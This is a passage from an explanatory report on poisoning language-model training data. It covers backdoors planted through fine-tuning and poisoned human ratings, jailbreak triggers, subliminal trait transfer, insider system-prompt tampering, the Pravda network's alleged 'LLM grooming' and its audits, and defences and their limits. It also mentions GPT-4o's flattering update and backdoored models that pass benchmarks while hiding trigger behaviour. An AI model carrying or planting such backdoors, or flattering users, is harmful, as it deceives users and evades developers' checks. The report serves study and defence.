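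GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched its answers to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The number also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

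The position of the poisoned examples in the training order also mattered. When they came first, training on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated Llama's backdoor. When they came last, the attack worked with at least 100 poisoned examples and a constant learning rate, but failed if the rate fell towards zero, as it often does in practice. A contributor can't usually choose the position, but a developer that shuffles its data creates the most effective arrangement for the attacker.

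The Llama runs show how easily a model learns a backdoor, but they don't show that the attack would go unnoticed. The model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 percent in one poisoned run, and to 50 percent in a comparison run without poison. The fine-tuning data was evidently poor, partly because it contained no multiple-choice questions, and a developer would probably have rejected either model.

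### Poisoned ratings

Human ratings usually influence a chatbot indirectly. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and it then scores the chatbot's own answers during reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity:

*loss = ln(1 + e^(score of rejected answer − score of preferred answer))*

The loss falls when the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one, so if a rater deliberately prefers the harmful answer, training raises that answer's score.

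In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater using about 42,500 real comparisons that Anthropic had published. They added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts, to make a chatbot that would comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

Swapping 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent of the data, was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Before the attack, the model picked the safer answer 73 percent of the time. Afterward, it did so only 42.5 percent of the time when the trigger was present, but its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall.

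Getting the behaviour into the chatbot took about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. It took that many mainly because the rater doesn't write the answers the chatbot generates during reinforcement learning. If the chatbot rarely gives a harmful answer, it has few chances to be rewarded for one. More poisoned prompts create more of those chances and make the reward model favour harmful answers by a wider margin. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the process tolerates some bad ratings because honest raters often disagree.

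An attacker with a narrower goal needed less poisoned data. When the poisoned examples covered only requests about murder, 3 percent was enough, but the backdoor seldom worked on other subjects.

If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5 percent of the ratings. One dishonest contractor could then have spoiled the reward model but probably not the chatbot, while two working together could have supplied 5 percent. This assumes that nobody checked their work and that, as in the experiment, the developer used the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning.

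Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts, which seems to contradict the fine-tuning results. Their evidence is that poisoning worked less well with two passes over data with 3 percent poison than with one pass over data with 5 percent. But a second pass repeats the same prompts, and they did not vary the dataset size, so their study and the fine-tuning study tested different things.

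The studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning only this stage, even 10 percent of its data, didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new harmful requests. Llama-3.1, however, learned one from a few dozen poisoned examples. One possible reason is that Llama-3.1 was already a capable assistant and its poisoned examples contained full, checked answers.

Newer methods may have removed some of the protection. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the rated answers without a separate reward model, so the chatbot doesn't have to generate a harmful answer before it can learn to give it. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024) that corrupting 0.5 percent of the comparisons could be enough against this method if the attacker chose the most influential ones.

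### Learning from hostile users

The usual example of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who then led the company's research division, wrote that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack.

Microsoft never explained publicly what the vulnerability was. Reporters found that Tay would repeat a user's words on request, which explains many of the worst posts without any learning by the model. Posts that weren't simple repetition could have come from the conversation in progress or from the public data Microsoft had used to build Tay. Hostile users controlled some of what Tay posted, but it is unknown whether their messages changed the underlying model, so Tay is weak evidence about data poisoning.

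In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Nobody was attacking the system, but the episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can change a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

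Hilel and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation of user feedback in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). Their attacker asks a chatbot to choose at random between a planted answer and a normal one, then upvotes the planted answer or downvotes the normal one. After preference training on these ratings, the model became more likely to give the planted answer to people who asked ordinary questions. The researchers used this method to add invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits to the model.

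This gets around the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr described, because the user's prompt supplies the answer that the rating then rewards. The attacker also needs no job, contract or dataset. However, the developer has to select those conversations for training, and the attacker's few ratings would compete with those of very many other users.

### Slanted examples and larger models

Slanted post-training data needs no trigger and can affect every user. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2 percent) were harmful. Depending on the set, the harmful examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, helpful answers to dangerous requests, or programs with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave a certain year.

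Bowen and colleagues easily taught GPT-4 and GPT-4o the political slant. After fine-tuning on the Biden examples, both models came close to the maximum bias score on new questions about him. This slant was much stronger than the brand preferences Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining data, which had almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

But the conditions favoured the attack. No further training followed the fine-tuning. The remaining examples were passages from books, so hardly any of them would have presented the other side. A commercial developer's data would probably include balanced answers about politicians.

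Larger open models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher for dangerous requests and 0.09 higher for political bias, on scales from 0 to 1. Larger models also scored higher for insecure code, but this could have been chance. Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

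Older results were mixed. In the label experiment by Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest one, but in their broader attack the largest model was the most resistant. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. A larger model is therefore more likely to be vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data, but size alone is a poor basis for judging a particular model.

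### Traits hidden in innocent-looking data

A developer can read a contractor's examples and remove obvious slant. That may not work for examples written by another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls.
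2. The teacher generates sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. A "student" model trains on the sequences and then names owls as its favourite animal more often.

The same thing happened with a teacher trained to behave harmfully. Its student produced harmful answers even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning they started from the same weights. An outsider doesn't have the weights of a private commercial model and so can't easily build a matching teacher. Open models are more exposed, because anyone can fine-tune a copy and publish its output for others to train on. A private developer could also compromise its own next model by training it on data from an earlier version that someone had tampered with.

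The effect may be fragile as well. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

*new weights = original weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A*

*B* and *A* are small tables of numbers, *r* sets their size, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. The transfer was usually strongest at intermediate values of *r* and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

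The effect also depended on the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers about animals. In one set-up, a student model named it in 50.4 percent when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9 percent when there was no system prompt. With another system prompt, used in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9 percent. A product that always uses one system prompt could therefore be more exposed than tests with mismatched prompts suggest.

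Later work has widened the range of what can transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, although it already had some of this skill. *Beyond Owls* also claims that backdoors can transfer. Other 2026 studies, including *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also fine-tuned their students with LoRA, so they don't settle whether the effect matters to a developer that trains every weight.

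For now, openly slanted text from a teacher model is probably the bigger risk. It can work even if the teacher and student don't share a base model, and a developer that generates millions of examples can't read them all.

### What an insider can do

An employee with access to the training data faces none of the hurdles that stop outsiders, because they can see the filters, choose when to add the poisoned data and test the result before release. One person could write a few dozen examples in a day, and those examples could affect every user of the finished model. Nobody can do the same to the web, because no one controls all the pages on a subject, and even a search engine's staff can change only which pages it shows.

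The best-documented cases involve system prompts. In February 2025, users found that the prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and evaded its review process.

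These changes took effect almost immediately and were easy to undo because they didn't alter the model's weights. They were also easy to detect. Users extracted the first prompt by asking questions, and the second change produced answers so strange that people noticed within hours.

There is less evidence about training itself. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance said the interference hadn't affected its commercial models. The case shows that an insider can disrupt training, but the aim was sabotage, and nothing suggests that he tried to plant a claim in the model.

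A company's leaders can also slant a model without breaking the rules. In June 2025 Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. His statement illustrates how much power a model's owner has over its sources, though it isn't evidence that xAI changed any data.

A change to training data would take effect more slowly than a new system prompt, but it would be much harder to find and reverse. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could compare one version with the next. They can't check a commercial model's training data this way, and a planted preference in its answers can look just like an accidental bias.

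## Reading audits of deployed chatbots

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial chatbots, so researchers audit the chatbots by asking them a fixed set of questions and counting the answers that repeat a false claim or cite a suspect source. This tests the product people use. But a false answer can come from the model's weights, a page the chatbot has just fetched, or the wording of the question, and the percentage of such answers doesn't show which.

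The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. Gizmodo wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 were now part of the ten largest AI models. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also said, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, that the content was in the chatbots' training data.

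NewsGuard made two claims that it hadn't tested. It opens by accusing the network of infiltrating "retrieved data", which points to live search. It then says that all 3.6 million articles are "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, although the chatbots in its audit cited only 92 of them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network began in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network is unrelated to the older site Pravda.ru.

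Its sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, much of it in translation. In early 2025 NewsGuard counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. About 40 published in Russian under the names of Ukrainian places, 70 were for European audiences and 30 for other regions, and the rest covered themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. By November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney was reporting about 182 domains across 74 countries (UTS, 2025).

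The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that a sample of the network's sites published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. The sample left out some of the busiest sites. UTS gives only about 155 stories a day, perhaps because that figure covers one site or counts each story once.

Few people read any of this. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month and the NATO site averaged 1,006, while the Russian state outlet RT had an estimated 14.4 million. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers, and its X accounts averaged 23.

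### What is known about its purpose

Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation to raise its pages in search results, so its operators clearly want search engines to find them. The claim that they also want to influence AI models is an inference, which the American Sunlight Project drew from the contrast between the network's huge output and its tiny audience. The Project named the tactic LLM grooming in February 2025. Its researchers referred more cautiously to the network's "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

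NewsGuard considers it confirmed that the Pravda network aims to influence AI. Its most direct evidence is a talk by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own network of fake news sites, and NewsGuard offers no evidence that he speaks for Pravda. He has also claimed that his sites "infected approximately 35 per cent" of the world's AI, which nobody could measure.

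The small audience has other possible explanations. Automated republishing costs very little, and a contractor paid by volume would produce the same sites whether or not anyone read them. The operators may well be targeting AI, but the sites don't show whether they are doing so through training or live search. The operators may never have had to choose, since the same pages could serve both.

### Four audits side by side

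About a month after NewsGuard published its report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the report's conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, entering the whole set four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

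The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, looked at the sources chatbots cite instead of the false claims they repeat. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), its analysts asked chatbots about five subjects related to the war in Ukraine and recorded every citation of a source they could attribute to the Russian state.

Miller, Perry and Devine's *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study from the British think tank Demos, examines a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles, including a claim that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products. Euronews reported on the study in July 2026, in Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned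 outlet*.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots or models | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Languages | English in the published examples | English | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | English, French, German |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 | 3,000 |
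| What counted | Repeating a false claim, even with a caveat | Confirming a false claim | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Treating the group's claims as legitimate or endorsing them |
| Main result | 33.55% | 5% | 18% | 16.6% |
| Other answers | 18.22% no response, 48.22% debunked | 95% did not support the claim | 82% cited no such source | 30.9% did not flag the source, 52% rejected or debunked the claim |
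| Links to Pravda sites | In 56 answers (12.4%) | In 34 answers (8%) | 2 links | Not reported |

The main results measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots improved between March and October 2025 or got worse by 2026. The figures for Pravda links are easier to compare. NewsGuard found these links in 12.4 percent of answers and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8 percent, a much smaller gap than the one between their main results of 33.55 and 5 percent.

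### Why the rates differ

NewsGuard tested each false claim with three prompts. The "innocent" one asked about the claim neutrally, the "leading" one assumed it was true, and the "malign" one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Two thirds of the prompts therefore pushed towards a false answer. In the ISD study, similar differences in wording raised the share of answers citing Russian state-attributed sources from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for slanted ones and 24 percent for those that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

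NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for its three prompt styles, so we can't tell from its total how often good-faith questions got false answers. Its published examples suggest that some did. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Four of the ten gave a false answer to a neutral question about whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard chose which examples to publish, so these may not be typical.

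The choice of claims affected citations even more clearly. In the Alyukov study, Pravda links appeared in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure Pravda stories, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. An auditor can raise or lower the citation rate considerably by changing the mix of questions. ISD asked mainly about heavily reported subjects, such as peace talks and refugees, which probably explains why it found only two Pravda links.

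Scoring rules also change the total. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation even if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Lawfare, an American publication on security and law, overlooked this rule when it wrote that the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact" a third of the time. In an earlier NewsGuard audit of Dougan's sites, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Counting the answers with disclaimers raised the rate from 26.7 to 31.8 percent.

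If caveats were equally common in the Pravda audit, leaving out the answers with caveats would lower its rate only to about 28 percent. That is still far above 5 percent, so scoring alone can't explain the difference. The Demos result depends more on which categories are counted. The share of problematic answers is 16.6 percent if it includes only those that served the operation's aims, but 47.5 percent if it also includes those that failed to flag the source.

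Results also differ between chatbots. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Gemini confirmed a false claim in 13.5 percent of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links were in Copilot's answers. Chatbots may differ partly because they search in different ways. FDD (2026), an American think tank, points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use different web search tools, and that Claude uses Brave. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, including two that didn't cite sources, but withheld the results for individual chatbots because it considers the problem systemic.

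Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. Alyukov and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs of runs:

*disagreement = questions scored differently in the two runs ÷ all questions*

For false claims, the average was 3 to 4 percent for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok but 17 percent for Gemini, so a single run of Gemini could be misleading. Repeating questions reduces this error but doesn't make the questions more representative. The 416 answers still cover only 13 questions, and NewsGuard's 450 cover 15 claims.

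### NewsGuard's case and its critics' case

NewsGuard argues that the Pravda network makes sense only as an attempt to reach machines. The network publishes millions of articles that hardly anyone reads, repeats the same claims on seemingly independent sites, and optimises its pages for search. Seven of the eight chatbots that cited sources linked to Pravda articles. Some answers cited the network even when they correctly rejected a claim, which could send readers to the false stories.

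On this view, an audit should include leading and malicious prompts because real users ask slanted questions and some want to produce propaganda. NewsGuard also warns that blocking the known sites wouldn't solve the problem, because the network keeps adding domains and its claims remain available from the original sources.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them. In their own test, four of 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They conclude that a user is likely to see such an answer only if the user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

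They attribute the Pravda links to data voids, because the links appeared only when the questions were so specific that few reliable pages could answer them. If grooming had succeeded, they would have expected links in answers to all kinds of questions. They also warn that exaggerating the threat is harmful. Russian propagandists use claims of influence to justify their budgets, and public alarm about disinformation can reduce trust in accurate news.

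The critics make the stronger case about how common the problem is, but their evidence doesn't show that manipulation is absent. Manipulators can exploit data voids, as Liu and colleagues did with their invented subjects. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes stories whether or not Western media cover them. Such a network would still fill some voids by accident. Riddle, a publication about Russia, also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

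The data-void account is also better at explaining the Pravda links than the false answers. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, at least 17 of the 21 false answers didn't use a Pravda link as support, and the chatbot with the most false answers was not the one that cited Pravda. The researchers acknowledge that some of the false answers might be hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no Pravda link. The chatbots might have found the false claims elsewhere, learned them in training, or accepted the premise of the question.

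Neither study can settle whether Pravda has influenced any model's training. Links are evidence about live search, so counting them can neither prove nor rule out an effect on the weights. Neither team sampled questions from real users, which would be necessary to estimate how often ordinary people see these claims.

### How to separate training from live search

The most direct check is to ask the same questions with live search on and off. Some chatbots have a setting for this, and developers usually offer the underlying model without search through an API, an interface for programmers. The difference gives a rough measure of what search contributes:

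*effect of live search = false answers with search on − false answers with search off*

A false answer with search off still isn't proof of poisoning, because a leading question can supply the claim. The auditor can test for this by inventing similar claims that nobody has published and asking about them in the same way:

*effect of published text on the weights ≈ false answers about published claims − false answers about invented claims*

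Both rates in the second formula must come from tests with search off. If a model accepts 12 percent of the published claims and 11 percent of the invented ones, its main weakness is a tendency to accept what users tell it. A large difference would suggest that the model learned the published claims in training, but it would not show which website they came from. The API version may also have different instructions and safeguards from the public chatbot, so the auditor should use the API version for both halves of each comparison.

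Comparing the sources in the answers can confirm that search was involved. The auditor opens each cited page, checks whether it contains the claim, and looks for the claim's original source. ISD found ChatGPT citing an RT article on an obscure Azerbaijani website, which a list of suspect domains would have missed. However, Perplexity's answers to Liu and colleagues showed that citing a source doesn't prove it influenced the answer.

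Dates can rule out training as the reason a chatbot repeats a claim. If the claim first appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting data for it, the model can't have learned it in pretraining. NewsGuard's 15 claims came from a period of almost three years, so a breakdown by date would have been informative. Published cutoffs can be imprecise, and post-training may include newer material, so claims from well after the stated date are the safest to use.

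Claims from before the cutoff are harder to interpret because the training data may contain debunkings as well as the false stories. A model could therefore be better at rejecting old falsehoods than new ones even if it was trained on a great deal of propaganda.

Auditors can examine the weights more closely in open base models, because live search and post-training don't interfere with memorisation tests like DFRLab's. It helps to compare these models with one whose developers tried to exclude such material, such as the model described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose training data was filtered for Russian state propaganda. But models from different developers differ in many other ways, so the best comparison is between copies of one model trained with and without the material. Even then, the result might not apply to a commercial chatbot.

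### The checks applied to one claim

Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, staged a video that appeared to show fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion burning an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard audited presented the story as true.

1. **Sources.** All four cited Pravda articles that made the claim. One chatbot even gave its article's date, February 20, 2025.
2. **Dates.** The two articles NewsGuard describes were from February 2025, and it published its audit on March 6. That left at most five weeks to collect the articles, train a model on them and release it. Olmo 3's training took longer than that even before post-training.
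3. **Search off.** NewsGuard doesn't report trying this. Without search, a model from that time should have had no information about the video. If it still answered yes, it was probably guessing, and a question about an invented incident would help to show that.
4. **Open base model.** A model whose data ended before February 2025 shouldn't be able to continue the Pravda article. If it could, the wording would be too predictable for a memorisation test.

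The first two checks are enough to attribute these answers to live search with near certainty. The Pravda network misled the chatbots in this case without needing to get anything into their training data.

The same checks can't identify the source of every claim. Stories about secret American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine were circulating long before the chatbots' probable cutoffs, so dates can't show whether a chatbot learned them in training or found them through search. DFRLab's test showed that Llama had memorised one such article, but the article came from RT. Even if a chatbot repeated the story with search off, an auditor couldn't attribute it to Pravda, because the network copies its material from outlets with far more readers.

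A test that worked in 2025 may also stop working. A model trained on data collected after March 2025 could repeat the effigy story, or NewsGuard's debunking of it, without searching the web, so an auditor who repeats the test needs new claims.

### State media in training data

The strongest evidence that propaganda has influenced deployed models through training concerns Chinese state media, not Pravda. Waight and colleagues, who showed that scripted news could shift an open model's answers, also gave commercial GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the articles, or copies of their wording, were in the training data.

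They then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

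Across 37 countries whose national language is spoken mostly within that country, models tended to favour the government more in that language where the press was less free. Larger versions of the models favoured China more in Chinese than smaller ones did. The team has since repeated several of the tests on newer models, with broadly the same results.

These comparisons can't isolate state media as the cause. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and censorship removes critical text as well as adding official text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the results of each of their studies could have other explanations, so they rely on the studies together. They believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", because governments wrote the material for people to read. Only 12 percent of the matching documents in their training dataset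 came from known government or news sites, which suggests most of the wording had spread through other websites.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows why a rise in government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages isn't necessarily evidence of a campaign either. In English training data, that share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, but much of the recent increase came from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent.

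The same researchers tested live search separately by giving models state media articles along with questions about disputed territories. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them, and English articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. A government can therefore influence answers through live search with the same articles that end up in training data.

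### Has any audit shown poisoned training?

None of these audits shows that deliberate poisoning of a deployed model's training data caused its answers. To show that, researchers would need evidence that someone planted the text to influence models, that the text was in the model's training data, and that it changed the model's answers. For Pravda, they have some evidence of intent and good evidence that the text affected answers through live search. For Chinese state media, they have good evidence that the text was in training data and reasonable evidence that it affected answers, but no evidence that it was intended to influence AI.

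The Demos study doesn't fill the gap. The answers in the study cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes the method as manipulating what models retrieve rather than attacking their training data. It also reports that 98 percent of the pages the team examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent, because any site that sets no restrictions does the same.

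Secrecy is part of the reason there is no proof. ISD concluded that it couldn't assess whether large-scale grooming was taking place because researchers have little access to data. A developer could search its own training set for Pravda articles and compare models trained with and without them, but no company has published such a test.

The audits tested models that OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek have since replaced with newer ones. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o, as did Alyukov and colleagues, who also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. ISD tested DeepSeek version 3.2. OpenAI told Euronews that GPT-4.1 Mini, which Demos tested, had been retired and had been available only through its API, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its finished product.

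Newer models may do better or worse. Their training data can include more Pravda articles, since the network's presence in Common Crawl grew sharply during 2025, but also more reporting that exposes the network. Their search tools may also rank sources differently. An assessor who needs a current figure has to rerun the questions on the version in use, with search on and off.

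## Choosing defences against planted data

Developers can act against planted text at every stage from collecting pages to running the finished product, but each defence stops only some attacks. Each also has a drawback, usually discarded data, added computing time or limits on what the model may do.

### Checks at collection

Several image datasets now publish cryptographic hashes, which act as digital fingerprints for their images. These hashes protect against an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images, but only if the maintainer computed them before the swap.

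Cryptographic hash checks also reject pictures that someone has only resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on CC-3M, using a copy of the dataset from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have lost the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep many of these, but an attacker can adjust a malicious picture until it matches too.

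For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order so that attackers can't time their edits. Bad edits lasted 2.5 hours on average, so if the copying took 24 hours, the snapshot would capture about 10 percent of them. The benefit of a random order is unclear because this figure isn't comparable with the 6.5 percent success rate they estimated for timed edits, which assumes the worst timing for the attacker.

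The other proposal was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in a snapshot to about a fifth. The text would be slightly older, and Wikimedia would have some extra work. Neither proposal helps with a false claim that no editor notices, which is more likely in obscure articles and smaller languages.

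Domain blocklists are easy to apply and remove sites that investigators have already identified. They miss copies on other sites, such as the many documents with Chinese state-coordinated wording that Waight and colleagues found outside known government and news sites. They can also remove innocent material. For example, blocking every domain with "Pravda" in its name would exclude long-established Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers.

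Common Crawl has no editors and no trusted original to compare against, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust material only if it appears on many different websites. This could backfire for text, because the Pravda network republishes the same stories on well over a hundred sites. Developers would also have to work out which sites are independent.

### Filters that look inside the page

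Quality filters score whole documents, so a 37-word comment on a 2,000-word article barely changes the score and gets through with the article. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to address this but didn't test any of them, so the weaknesses and trade-offs in the table are inferences from how each change would work.

| Change | What it could stop | What it would miss | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
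| Remove comments or filter them separately | Text planted under other people's articles | Pages the attacker owns | Loss of useful discussion, such as technical advice |
| Give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account | Mass posting by bots | Posts from registered accounts | Less text from small, honest blogs |
| Compare versions of a page from successive crawls | Comments added between crawls | Pages with no earlier version | Storing and matching old crawls |

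Treating comments separately looks the most promising because it deals with the planted passage and leaves the article alone. Reducing a page's weight is weaker, since an attacker could offset a halved weight by planting twice as many comments. Comparing versions of a page wouldn't work for many pages, because about 36 percent of the addresses in Common Crawl's December 2025 release hadn't appeared in earlier crawls. Honest pages also gain new comments all the time.

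Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85.2 percent of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, so safer default settings in WordPress could protect more pages than any one developer's filter. These measures would make it harder for readers to comment, while most of the benefit would go to AI companies.

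Hu and colleagues warn that a filter has to catch almost all the poison if a small amount is enough for an attack. The required share depends on how much the attacker can plant:

*share the filter must catch > 1 − documents needed ÷ documents planted*

If an attack needs 250 documents and 2,500 poisoned ones reach the filter, the filter must catch more than 90 percent of them, or more than 99 percent if 25,000 reach it. A filter that strict will also remove honest text. Wrongly removing just 1 percent of the 3.15 billion documents behind Olmo 3's final mix would discard about 31 million documents. A developer could probably do without them, but nobody could read everything the filter removed to find the poisoned documents.

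### Detecting poisoned examples

A developer can look for signs of poisoning instead of judging quality. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for pictures and captions, describes several approaches. Clustering and spectral methods search a model's internal representations of its training examples for a group that stands apart. Forensic methods trace a bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it, so they help only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

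These methods also need different kinds of access. Defences applied during or after training generally require access to the model's weights, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Many defences applied after training also need a small set of data known to be clean. The model's developer has both, but customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have the weights.

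Poison that reads like ordinary text is hard to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones in a set of maths problems. They tried filters that flag the most unusual examples and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1:

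*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. Even the best filter missed most of the poisoned examples. Filters like these should do better against gibberish, which looks nothing like the text around it. Rewriting pages with a language model also removes most gibberish but usually keeps false claims.

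### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring a model's general ability. If none of the questions contains the trigger, a model with a well-made backdoor answers them as a clean model would. This is why Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents matched the clean ones on standard tests.

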